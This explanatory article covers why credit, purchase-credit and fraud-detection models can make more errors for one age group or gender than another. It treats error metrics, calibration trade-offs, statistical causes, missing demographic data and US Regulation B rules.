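# Accuracy gaps by age and gender in credit and payment decisions

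## How credit and payment decisions are automated and how errors are counted

Banks, card issuers, online shops and payment firms use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, who may pay for a purchase later, and which accounts or payments to block as fraud. These models use records of past customers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to leave a debt unpaid or to be an impostor. An accuracy gap exists when a model errs more often for one group than for another, or when its errors for one group tend to go in the same direction. A gap between younger and older people, or between women and men, can mean that reliable payers in one group go without credit more often than equally reliable payers in the other, even if nobody at the lender intended it.

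The number of decisions is large, for example in purchase credit, which shops offer at checkout so that customers can pay by invoice, by instalments or at a later date. Six firms that offer it as a short loan in four interest-free payments made 335.8 million such loans in 2023, averaging $135 each, according to *The Buy Now, Pay Later Market*, a 2025 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance.

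### From application to decision

When a 23-year-old asks a bank for a personal loan, the bank takes facts such as income and the amount requested from the application form. It also orders the applicant's credit file, which is a credit bureau's record of their loans and repayments. A model then turns these facts into a score, or directly into a predicted risk of default.

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to build a credit model simple enough to fit on a card. The model uses five facts about a borrower, each worth a whole number of points, to predict whether they will fall seriously behind on payments within two years. A person who has used their whole credit card limit gets 10 points, a person who has used half gets 5, and having a real-estate loan takes one point off. A table converts the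 total into a predicted risk. The lender then chooses a cutoff based on how much risk it will tolerate, and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above it. Commercial models can be far more complicated, but they follow the same sequence of data, score, cutoff and decision.

Now suppose the same person chooses to pay later for a $140 basket at an online checkout. The lender asks for much less information. The CFPB surveyed five US lenders for *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2022) and found that they usually asked for a name, address, phone number, email address and date of birth. Some also asked for the last four digits of the Social Security number. Four of the five used credit-bureau data, typically obtained through a "soft" inquiry that other lenders cannot see, and all five looked at how returning customers had repaid them before. Affirm, one of the five, stated in January 2026 that its customers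 apply anew each time and that its models consider the purchase itself along with credit history and past payments to Affirm.

At checkout, a lender may approve an application, decline it or make a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan or a larger down payment. Lenders made few counteroffers in 2020, but by 2022 counting them as approvals raised the approval rate across six lenders by about 8 percentage points, to 79%, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Use of Buy Now, Pay Later and Other Unsecured Debt* (2025).

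A fraud check runs alongside the credit model and can end the request whatever the credit score. It assesses whether applicants are who they claim to be and intend to pay. The lenders in the 2022 survey compared applicants' personal details with those of people linked to earlier fraud, and three of the five had an outside firm match the birth date against the name, address, phone number and email. Banks run similar checks when someone opens an account, and payment firms run them when money moves. Some systems use two cutoffs. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) proposes a rule that approves a payment if its risk score is below the lower cutoff, rejects it if the score reaches the upper one, and sends it to review if the score falls in between.

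### Wrong refusals and missed defaults

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A wrong refusal turns down someone who would have repaid or, in a fraud check, someone who is not a fraudster. A missed default occurs when a lender accepts someone who then does not repay. A group's wrong refusal rate is its number of wrong refusals divided by the number of people in the group who would have repaid. Its missed default rate is its number of missed defaults divided by the number who would not have repaid.

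Take 1,000 invented applicants, 200 of them younger and 800 older, and a model that applies one cutoff to everybody.

| | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 160 | 720 | 880 |
| Would repay, but the model refuses | 32 | 72 | 104 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, and the model refuses | 28 | 60 | 88 |
| Wrong refusal rate | 20% | 10% | 11.8% |
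| Missed default rate | 30% | 25% | 26.7% |
| Accuracy (share of correct decisions) | 78% | 88.5% | 86.4% |

A younger person who would have repaid is twice as likely to be refused as an older person who would have repaid. The model is also worse at identifying younger people who will not repay, so it distinguishes good risks from bad less accurately among the young, rather than simply being stricter with them. The overall accuracy of 86.4% does not show these differences because four in five applicants are older and their results dominate the average.

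Accuracy is a poor guide for another reason. A lender that accepted all 1,000 applicants would be right 88% of the time, more often than the model, and would have no protection against default. The same thing happens with real loans. *CredWise* (2026) tests a credit model on 56,311 loans from 2018, refusing above a predicted risk of 23%. The model misjudged 34.4% of the borrowers who repaid and 35.2% of those who defaulted, which makes about 65% of its decisions correct. Accepting everyone would have been correct 84% of the time. The model still has a use, since a default normally costs a lender much more than a lost customer. (*CredWise* also breaks its results down by employment length, home ownership, loan term and income verification, though not by age or gender.)

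Accuracy is especially misleading for fraud detection because fraud is rare. Only about 1% of the applications in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) are fraudulent, so a model that blocks nobody is about 99% accurate. Fraud teams therefore tend to limit the share of legitimate customers they wrongly refuse, and try to catch as much fraud as they can within that limit. *FairGBM* (2022) uses a limit of 5% for online account openings at a large European bank. Among 10,000 applications with 1% fraud, this allows 495 wrong refusals, compared with 100 fraudulent applications. If the model reached that limit, about five out of six people it blocked would be legitimate customers, even if it caught every fraudster.

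### What "false positive" means

Most of the literature reports false positives and false negatives instead of wrong refusals and missed defaults. What these terms mean depends on which outcome is called "positive", and this varies between papers. In fraud work, the positive outcome is usually fraud. This is the case in *Turning the Tables* (2022), which introduces a set of bank-account fraud data, so a false positive there is an honest applicant whom the bank rejects. *CredWise* treats default as positive, so its false positives are also wrong refusals. *The more the merrier* (2025) treats repayment as positive, so its false positives are missed defaults. Participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), who devised their own tests of a credit model, also treated the good outcome as positive. They used the false negative rate for people with good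 credit whom the model predicted to have bad credit.

| Work | Positive outcome | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Turning the Tables* | fraud | wrong refusal | missed fraud |
| *CredWise* | default | wrong refusal | missed default |
| *The more the merrier* | repayment | missed default | wrong refusal |
| *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* | good credit | missed default | wrong refusal |

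Confusion over which outcome counts as positive also affects named fairness criteria. "Predictive equality" requires equal false positive rates across groups. In a fraud check, where fraud is the positive outcome, this protects honest customers in one group from being blocked more often than those in another. In a credit study where repayment is the positive outcome, a model can satisfy predictive equality and still reject good payers in one group at twice the rate of another.

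### Ranking and calibration

Error rates depend on the cutoff the lender picks, so researchers also measure how well the scores rank borrowers by risk. The most common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Suppose two defaulters had predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three people who repaid had 5%, 10% and 20%. The defaulter has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A lower AUC among the young than among the old means that the model ranks the young less accurately.

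Calibration measures whether predicted risks are the right size. Of the people to whom a model assigns a 10% risk, about 10% should default. The AUC does not measure this, and halving all five risks above would leave it unchanged. If 10% of the men with a predicted risk of 10% default, but only 5% of the women, the model overstates women's risk. This systematic error can occur even if the model ranks women very well relative to one another.

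Good calibration in both groups does not guarantee equal error rates. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that ties the measures together. Write *d* for the share of a group that would default, *m* for its missed default rate, *q* for the share of refusals that are correct and *w* for the wrong refusal rate. Then

$$w = \frac{d}{1-d} \times \frac{1-q}{q} \times (1-m)$$

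In the 1,000-applicant example, 28 of the 60 refusals of younger people are correct (47%), as are 60 of the 132 refusals of older people (45%). A lender that checked only this share would find the two groups nearly alike. But the default share is 20% among younger people and 10% among older people, and the formula gives a wrong refusal rate of 20% for the younger group and 10% for the older group.

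*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives another example, using a score built to be calibrated in two groups, A and B, where A has the higher underlying risk. At a common cutoff of 0.50, the equivalent of the wrong refusal rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, while the model misses 28.2% of the true cases in A and 52.6% in B. Lowering B's cutoff to 0.30 brings both of B's rates to about 27%, close to A's. But two people with the same predicted risk of 40% then get different decisions because of their group, which the law often forbids or restricts when groups are defined by age or gender.

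### Gaps in approvals and scores

An approval gap is a difference in the share of applicants that a lender accepts, and a score gap is a difference in average scores. Both are easier to measure than an accuracy gap because they don't require knowing who would have repaid, but they can't be used in its place.

A model could accept 80 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men and still make more errors about the women. If 80 people in each group would repay, and the model accepts 68 of those women and 76 of those men, it wrongly refuses 15% of the women who would repay and 5% of the men. The other 12 women and 4 men it accepts would not repay. Approval rates can also differ when error rates are the same. If 90 of the women and 70 of the men would repay, and in each group the model refuses 10% of those who would repay and accepts 20% of those who would default, it accepts 83 women and 69 men. The average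 scores would probably differ too, because more of the women would repay.

The second result holds more generally. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that even an error-free model will generally produce unequal approval rates, because it reproduces any difference in outcomes between groups. For a yes-or-no decision, approval rates and error rates can both be equal across groups only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model's decisions carry no information about repayment.

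A gap in approval rates between age groups does not show whether a credit model is less accurate for one of them. In the CFPB's 2022 survey of US purchase credit, five lenders approved 69% of applicants aged 18 to 24 and 77% of those aged 51 to 64 in 2021. Among loans made that year in the CFPB's later study of six lenders, the youngest borrowers defaulted on 3.5% and the 51-to-64 group on 2.0%. These figures are consistent with a model that judges both groups equally well, but also with one that rejects many reliable young applicants, because the default rates cover only granted loans. The approval rate also depends on how it is counted. The overall rate for 2021 is 73% in the 2022 survey, which counts people, and 78% in the later study, which counts applications, includes counteroffers and adds a lender.

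### Combined subgroups

Separate checks by age and gender can both miss a group that fares badly. Suppose that half of each age group are men among the 880 people in the first example who would repay. The model wrongly refuses 28 of the 80 younger men, 4 of the 80 younger women, 24 of the 360 older men and 48 of the 360 older women. The age totals are unchanged, and men and women have the same error rate of 11.8% (52 of 440). Yet the rate for younger men is 35%, compared with 20% for all younger people and 5% for younger women.

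The computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues called this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to fix a result. Grazioso and colleagues recommend treating each combination of attributes as a separate group, but every added attribute multiplies the number of groups and shrinks each one. With only 80 young men who would repay, the 35% figure has a margin of sampling error from roughly 25% to 45%. A missed default rate for young men would rest on even fewer people, since only 40 of the younger applicants, men and women together, would not repay. Kearns and colleagues addressed the problem of small groups by weighting each subgroup's disparity by the subgroup's size, which keeps noise in tiny groups from dominating the result but also gives less weight to real harm that affects few people.

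### What the evidence can observe

All these examples assume knowledge of what refused applicants would have done, which no lender has. The sources of evidence on age and gender differ in how well they address this problem. Credit files follow people across many lenders, so researchers can sometimes see whether a person refused by one lender went on to repay another, and the files usually contain a birth date. They don't cover people who have no file. A single lender's loan records may include gender and the exact inputs to the decision, but they contain repayment data only for loans that the lender made. Fraud datasets label each application or payment as fraudulent or legitimate, but those labels can be wrong, particularly where the firm blocked someone and never investigated. Complaints and legal rulings can reveal which facts a firm used against a particular customer and whether it could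 justify using them, but they can't provide an error rate. In experiments with remedies, researchers change the data, the model or the cutoff and rescore the same past cases. They can then measure directly how many wrong refusals a change removes and how many missed defaults it adds, but only for the people whom past lending decisions left in the data.

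## Why a model can make more errors for one group

A model can be less accurate for one age group or gender even if its programmers made no mistakes and the lender applies the same rule to everyone. Economists and computer scientists have traced such gaps to noisy or thin records, attributes left out of the model, too few past customers from the group, missing outcomes for refused applicants, and real differences in default rates. Several of these causes can be present at once, but they need different remedies.

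### Noisy or sparse records

A credit file is an imperfect measure of how reliably someone repays, and it is less precise when it covers one card for eight months than when it covers six accounts over twenty years. In 1972, the economist Edmund Phelps worked out how imprecise measurement affects hiring. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) gives the algebra, which also applies to lending.

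Suppose each applicant has a true creditworthiness, measured in points, that varies around the group average *m* with variance *V*. The credit file gives a signal *s*, which equals the true value plus a random error with variance *E*. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the true value is

$$m + k(s - m), \qquad k = \frac{V}{V + E}$$

The factor *k* is the covariance of the signal and the true value, divided by the variance of the signal. Because the error is unrelated to the true value, the covariance is *V* and the variance of the signal is *V* + *E*, so *k* = *V* / (*V* + *E*). This factor measures the file's reliability. It is 1 for a file without error and approaches 0 for a file with almost no information, where the lender relies almost entirely on the group average.

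If *V* is 400, a standard deviation of 20 points, then a long file with an error variance of 100 has a reliability of 0.8, and a thin file with an error variance of 600 has a reliability of 0.4. If two applicants both have signals 30 points above average, the lender should estimate that the applicant with the long file is 24 points above average and the applicant with the thin file is 12 points above.

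The lower figure is correct on average, because many thin-file applicants with such a high signal owe part of it to chance. But it is too low for those who really are that good. Applicants whose true value is 30 points above average get a mean estimate of 24 points above average if they have long files, and 12 if they have thin ones. If the lender accepts only people whose estimate is at least 15 points above average, it will refuse 13% of these applicants with long files and 62% of those with thin files.

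Weak payers with thin files benefit from the same effect, because the formula pulls their estimates up towards the average. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977 that these gains and losses cancel. If employers pay each worker their expected productivity, two equally productive groups earn the same average wage, however noisy the signal is. Aigner and Cain therefore denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination.

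Their objection is weaker for loans, because a lender usually accepts or refuses an applicant and cannot partly approve one with a thin file. With a cutoff 15 points above average, the lender in the example accepts 20% of people with long files and 12% of people with thin files, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. With a cutoff 15 points below average, it accepts 80% of people with long files and 88% of people with thin files. Thin files therefore hurt a group most when the lender is selective. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) extends the theory to applicants who can spend money or effort to look better, and finds that those with more precise signals still do better at approval on average.

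All this assumes that the lender knows how reliable each file is. A model that ignored file length would apply the same *k* to everyone, about 0.53 if the two kinds of file were equally common, and would give both applicants 16 points. It would overrate thin-file applicants with high signals and underrate those with low signals. Including the number and age of accounts in the model can correct this, but it cannot make a thin file more informative.

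### An omitted attribute

Lenders often leave gender out of a model, either because the law requires it or because they think it fairer. Suppose that half the applicants with identical files are women and half are men, and that 6% of the women and 10% of the men default. A model that leaves out gender predicts a risk of 8% for all of them. This is the correct average, but it overstates the women's risk and understates the men's, each by two percentage points. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 7% would refuse all these applicants, even though the women's actual risk is below the cutoff. If the cutoff were 9%, the lender would accept them all, including the men, whose actual risk is above it.

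A group's share of the data affects how large its error is. If women are only a quarter of past borrowers, the model predicts 9%, which is three points too high for women and one point too low for men. The prediction is closer to the larger group's rate because most of the data comes from that group.

A medical example shows the same mechanism in real data. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American survey participants, assuming that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. A model that left out race and ethnicity put a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15%, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. With this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have one they did not need.

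Leaving gender out does no harm in some circumstances. The simplest is when the error doesn't change which side of the cutoff an applicant falls on. A lender that accepts anyone with a risk below 12% would accept both the women and the men in the example whether or not it knew their gender. Leaving gender out also does no harm if the recorded facts already account for the difference. For example, if women default less often only because they borrow less relative to their income, then women and men with the same income and debt have the same risk. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) proves that the best score under this condition remains the best estimate for both groups, even if the lender knows which group an applicant belongs to.

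The other inputs may also reveal gender indirectly. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a review, reports that models are often calibrated for each group without special adjustment when their inputs predict group membership well enough. If the inputs predict it only partly, some of the error remains. Suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men in the example share some recorded fact that has no other connection with default. A flexible model will predict 6.8% for people with that fact and 9.2% for the rest. It still overstates women's risk by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2 points before, and a lender using a 7% cutoff would refuse one woman in five. Group-blind models can therefore be miscalibrated even if nobody was careless in building them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) makes this point about its own test of a lender's data.

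Adding the attribute may not be enough if the same fact predicts default differently in each group. Suppose that nine in ten borrowers are older, and that half of each age group have been in their job for less than a year. Among older borrowers, 15% of those in new jobs default, compared with 5% of the rest. Among younger borrowers, the rates are 9% and 8%. A model that adds an effect for age to an effect for time in the job will predict about 13% for younger people in new jobs and 4% for other younger people. Its average prediction for younger people is correct, at 8.5%, but a 12% cutoff would reject all those in new jobs, even though only 9% of them default. The problem disappears if the model can learn a separate effect of job tenure for each age group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, recommend group-specific models in such cases, provided that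 the outcomes are measured accurately.

### Few training examples

Even a model with the right inputs has to learn from a limited number of past borrowers. If the true default rate for some type of customer is 10%, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points when it is based on 10,000 customers and 3 points when it is based on 100. Suppose a lender refuses any type of customer whose estimated default rate is above 12%. With a sample of 100, it has about a one-in-five chance of seeing 13 or more defaults and wrongly refusing everyone of that type. With 10,000 customers, this mistake would almost never happen.

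Such errors are random and can also work in a group's favor. But the lender would accept people whose true risk is below the cutoff without any error, so an error can't help them and can lead to a rejection.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, measured how error gaps change as the training data grows. Their theory describes the error for each group with a curve,

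$$\text{error} = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

where *n* is the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as examples accumulate, while *δ* is the error that remains however many there are. If two groups have different values of *δ*, more examples of the same kind cannot close the gap.

In one of their experiments, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year in a dataset of 32,561 people, without being given their gender. It misclassified 44.8% of the high-earning women as low earners, compared with 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in this error rate by 40%. When the researchers extrapolated the trend to unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points remained, along with a gap of about 8 points in the rate of low earners misclassified as high earners. In predicting ratings from book reviews, by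 contrast, they found that collecting more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

A group's share of the data does not by itself determine how accurate a model is for that group. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, White patients made up 70.8% of the sample but did not have the lowest error. Giving each group its own model is not always best either. In preliminary tests, separate models increased the error for both groups because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group's data.

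### Outcomes missing for refused applicants

A lender has repayment data only for the loans it made, so it trains its model on accepted applicants but uses it to assess everyone who applies. Kozodoi (2019) calls this sample bias in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*.

A model can underestimate risk for the group that loan officers screened more strictly. Suppose younger and older applicants have identical files. Half of each group have secure jobs and a default risk of 5%, and half have insecure jobs and a risk of 25%, so both groups have an average risk of 15%. Loan officers learn about job security in an interview but do not record it. They accept all the older applicants, but only the younger ones with secure jobs. A model trained on the resulting loans predicts a risk of 15% for older applicants and 5% for younger ones. At a cutoff of 10%, it will accept every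 younger applicant and refuse every older one.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this "bias reversal". They assume that outcomes exist only for people the decision-maker selected, and that the decision-maker was prejudiced against one group and used information missing from the data. The more harshly the decision-maker then treated a group, the more favorably the trained model treats it, and the less accurate the prediction becomes. In the example, the model understates the risk of the young by ten percentage points, but it would look perfectly calibrated if the lender tested it only on its existing young borrowers, of whom 5% defaulted.

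The old prejudice does carry over if the model learns to imitate the officers' decisions, or if the lender records refused applicants as people who did not repay. In the second case, the young would appear to default at a rate of 52.5%, because half were refused and 5% of the rest defaulted. Rambachan and Roth tested the theory with records of police searches in New York, altering the data to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias increased, a model trained on what the searches had found rated fewer African Americans as high-risk, while models trained to predict whether police would search someone rated more of them as high-risk.

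Some errors also last longer than others because lenders don't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Suppose a group's true default risk is 10% and a lender refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above 12%. If a small sample leads the lender to estimate the group's risk at 7%, it will accept the group's members and later see the extra defaults. If the estimate is 13%, it will refuse them and get no new evidence. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) argues that a mismatch between the training data and the population can therefore grow over time. Even when random errors go in both directions, the ones that cause wrong refusals last, especially for groups the lender knew little about at the start.

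"Reject inference" methods assign presumed outcomes to refused applicants so that a model can learn from them too. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) compares several of these methods on synthetic data, where the true outcomes are known. Ignoring the refused applicants produced the training sample least like the full population. All the methods achieved a higher AUC than a model that ignored refused applicants, but only some beat it on the other measures of accuracy. Guessing the missing outcomes can thus introduce new errors. Lending to some people near the cutoff is a more direct way to learn their outcomes, but it costs more.

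### Different default rates

Error rates can differ between groups even when data are plentiful and every prediction is as good as the available information allows. In the earlier example, where women have a risk of 6% and men 10%, a group-aware model assigns both risks correctly. At a cutoff of 7%, the lender accepts all the women and refuses all the men, although nine in ten of those men would have repaid. The wrong refusal rate is therefore zero for women and 100% for men. It was 100% for both under the group-blind model, so correcting the calibration created the gap.

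Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is general. They considered three requirements: predicted risks should be calibrated in each group, people who will default should have the same average predicted risk in both groups, and people who will repay should also have the same average predicted risk in both groups. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same default rate.

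A few lines of algebra show why. Let *x* be the average predicted risk of people who repay and *y* that of people who default, with the same values in both groups. If a share *d* of a group defaults, its average predicted risk is (1 − *d*)*x* + *dy*. Calibration requires this average to equal *d*, so

$$d = x + d(y - x)$$

The equation holds for two different values of *d* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, meaning that everyone who repays has a predicted risk of zero and everyone who defaults has a predicted risk of 100%. Suppose instead that *x* is 4% and *y* is 24%. The average prediction is then 5% in a group where 5% default, which is correct, but only 7% in a group where 15% default, which is less than half the true rate.

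A similar constraint applies to yes-or-no decisions. It follows from the formula for the wrong refusal rate that Chouldechova derived in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Suppose that in both groups half of all refusals are correct and the lender misses 40% of defaults. If 5% of one group and 15% of the other would default, the wrong refusal rates are 3.2% and 10.6%. To lower the second group's rate to 3.2% while keeping half of its refusals correct, the lender would have to miss 82% of that group's defaults.

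Both results arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

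The exceptions are narrow. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) lists equal underlying rates and a model that never makes a false positive, which in lending would mean no wrong refusals. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three requirements only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost the same default rate. When default rates differ only slightly, the gap in wrong refusal rates can be small but still large in relative terms. Under the same assumptions as before, default rates of 3.5% and 2.0%, like those the CFPB found among younger and older purchase-credit borrowers, imply wrong refusal rates of 2.2% and 1.2%.

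Reich attributes the pattern to shrinkage, which also affects thin files. Even if scores are equally informative for two groups, shrinkage pulls the scores of good payers towards a lower number in the group with the lower average ability to repay. In her illustrative model, the group averages are one unit apart and the scores capture half the variation in ability within each group. The scores are calibrated, the cutoff is the same for everyone, and knowing an applicant's group would not change any prediction. At a high cutoff, the lender accepts 29% of the creditworthy people in the stronger group and 9% of those in the weaker one. At a low cutoff, it accepts 97% and 88%.

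She found the same pattern in US survey data, using assets, debt and income to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with education beyond high school reported that they had paid, compared with 89% of the others. At every cutoff, the model was more likely to reject reliable payers from the less educated group, although it had no information on education.

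Researchers disagree about whether such a gap is a fault. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a lender should estimate risk as accurately as it can and treat equally risky people alike. On this view, error rates are expected to differ when groups have different distributions of risk, and forcing the rates to match would mean treating equally risky people differently. Reich gives more weight to reliable applicants, whose chance of getting a loan depends on how other members of their group behave.

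The two positions agree that a calibrated score is not sufficient. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a bank could base its predictions on neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, and still be calibrated. It would then refuse people in poorer areas whom it could have identified as creditworthy with better information. So even when groups default at different rates, the lender may be able to remove part of the error gap.

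### Which causes a lender can correct

To separate that part, Chen and colleagues divide a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance, and the gap between two groups into the differences in each. Noise is the error that would remain if the lender made the best possible prediction from the facts it has. Bias is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction differs from the best one, for instance because the model is too simple. Variance is the error that arises because the model's predictions depend on the particular sample it was trained on. A thin file adds noise, an omitted attribute adds bias, and a small number of training examples adds variance.

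The size of each part of the error can be a poor guide to its importance. For the women who have a 6% risk of default but whom the group-blind model gives 8%, the noise, measured as average squared error, is 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564, while the bias is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004. Leaving out gender accounts for less than 1% of the total error and would barely affect an overall accuracy score, yet with a 7% cutoff it causes the lender to refuse all of these women.

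A more flexible model can reduce bias, and more examples can reduce variance. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can equalize the expected errors only by using new information or by making predictions for one of the groups worse than they need to be.

| Cause | More past borrowers | More facts about each applicant | Better model | Group attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
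| Noisy or thin files | No | Yes | No | No |
| Omitted attribute | No | If they explain the difference or reveal the group | If the inputs already reveal the group | Yes, if the model can use it flexibly |
| Few training examples | Yes, from that group | No | Partly | No |
| Outcomes missing for refused applicants | Only if they resemble those refused | If they include what past decision-makers saw | Partly, through reject inference | No |
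| Different default rates | No | Narrows the gap in error rates | Narrows it if predictions improve | No |

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, draw a simpler distinction for credit scores. "Modeling bias" comes from how a model turns a credit file into a prediction. The model may apply one formula to groups that need different ones, or the larger group may dominate the training data. "Data bias" comes from the credit files. They may be short, lenders may not report some missed payments to the credit bureau, or shocks such as sudden income loss may make a group's defaults harder to predict. Despite its name, data bias need not push predictions in one direction, and much of it is what Chen and colleagues call noise.

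A lender can test for modeling bias by training a separate model for each group, or by giving the smaller group more weight, and checking whether the accuracy gap shrinks. If the gap hardly changes, the more likely explanation is that the files contain too little information. Both tests require the lender to know each past borrower's group, even if the final model doesn't use group as an input.

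## Why age and gender data are missing and how auditors estimate them

Lenders often cannot supply the age or gender data needed to compare errors between groups. They may never have collected the data, may have them for only some customers, or may hold them but have to keep them out of the model.

A lender that records applicants' age or gender can measure its errors for each group. American mortgage lenders, for example, must record applicants' sex but may not let it affect the decision. Their models may overstate women's risk for that reason, but anyone with access to the records can find the error by comparing predicted and actual defaults for each sex. The same error can exist for most American credit cards and personal loans, but nobody can calculate it because nobody recorded the applicants' sex.

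Partial records are common where customers can choose whether to answer or where a firm has changed its forms. The job site Jobindex recorded gender as "Not provided" for everyone who registered a CV after September 2021, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). The site therefore has gender data for many users who registered earlier but not for newer ones.

Uneven records can hide an accuracy gap completely. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men would repay a loan. A lender wrongly refuses 5% of returning customers, whose gender it knows, and 15% of new customers, whose gender it does not know. If 600 of the women and 200 of the men are new, the true wrong refusal rates are 11% for women and 7% for men, but both rates are 5% among the people whose gender is on file.

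Age is usually easier to study than gender. Lenders need to know that an applicant is old enough to sign a contract, and fraud checks often match the date of birth against other records. Gender has no such routine use, although some countries encode it in official identifiers, such as Italy's tax code and Sweden's personal identity number.

### Rules in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction. Congress added age, race and other grounds in 1976. The CFPB's Regulation B, which implements the act, has separate rules on what lenders may ask and how they may use the answers.

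The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, but not age. An application form may ask for a title such as Ms. or Mr. if the title is marked as optional, but the form's wording must otherwise be neutral as to sex.

The ban on asking about sex has several exceptions. Lenders must ask when someone applies for certain loans secured by a home. They must also record the sex of the main owners of many small businesses that apply for credit. The CFPB narrowed the small-business rule on May 1, 2026. According to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule no longer covers merchant cash advances, small loans or agricultural loans, and lenders no longer have to report prices or reasons for denial. A court order or an agreement with an enforcement agency can also permit a lender to collect data on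 sex.

Outside these cases, a lender may ask about sex to test its own compliance with the act. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. Because answering is optional, even a lender that runs such a test is likely to have gender for only some applicants.

The law gives lenders a limited incentive to test themselves. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* generally prevents government agencies and applicants from obtaining the results of a self-test for use in a case under the act. This protection applies only if the test creates information that the lender could not derive from its loan files, and only if the lender corrects any likely violation. A statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify, so a lender that estimated gender from the names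 in its files and found a gap would probably have no protection.

The rules on using age and sex also differ. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, even if using it would make a model more accurate. Lenders may use age in a credit score if the scoring system is "demonstrably and statistically sound" and age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. For example, if a scorecard gives 10 points to people in their twenties and 25 to people in their forties, its most favored group under 62, it must give at least 25 to everyone aged 62 or over, but it may give young applicants fewer points than anyone else.

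A lender may also use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone older. It could then correct the error in the earlier example, where a short time in a job predicted default among older borrowers but hardly at all among younger ones. It could not use separate scorecards for women and men. A loan officer who decides without a qualifying scoring system may consider age only to assess some other fact, such as whether a short employment history is normal for someone who has just started work.

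Lenders have to recheck a scoring system periodically to show that it still predicts risk. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) suggests comparing default rates across score ranges, or checking whether the mix of applicants has changed. Neither check compares age groups, so a system could pass both and still predict risk poorly for young applicants.

That 2026 document is the rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, also known as disparate impact, a policy that treated everyone alike could be unlawful if it disproportionately affected a protected group and lacked an adequate justification. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the earlier regulation, had recognized the test since 1977, relying on congressional reports from the time of the act. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability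 as far as possible. The CFPB proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments and adopted the rule as proposed on April 22, 2026.

Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion can still be unlawful if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. An unintended accuracy gap would not meet that description.

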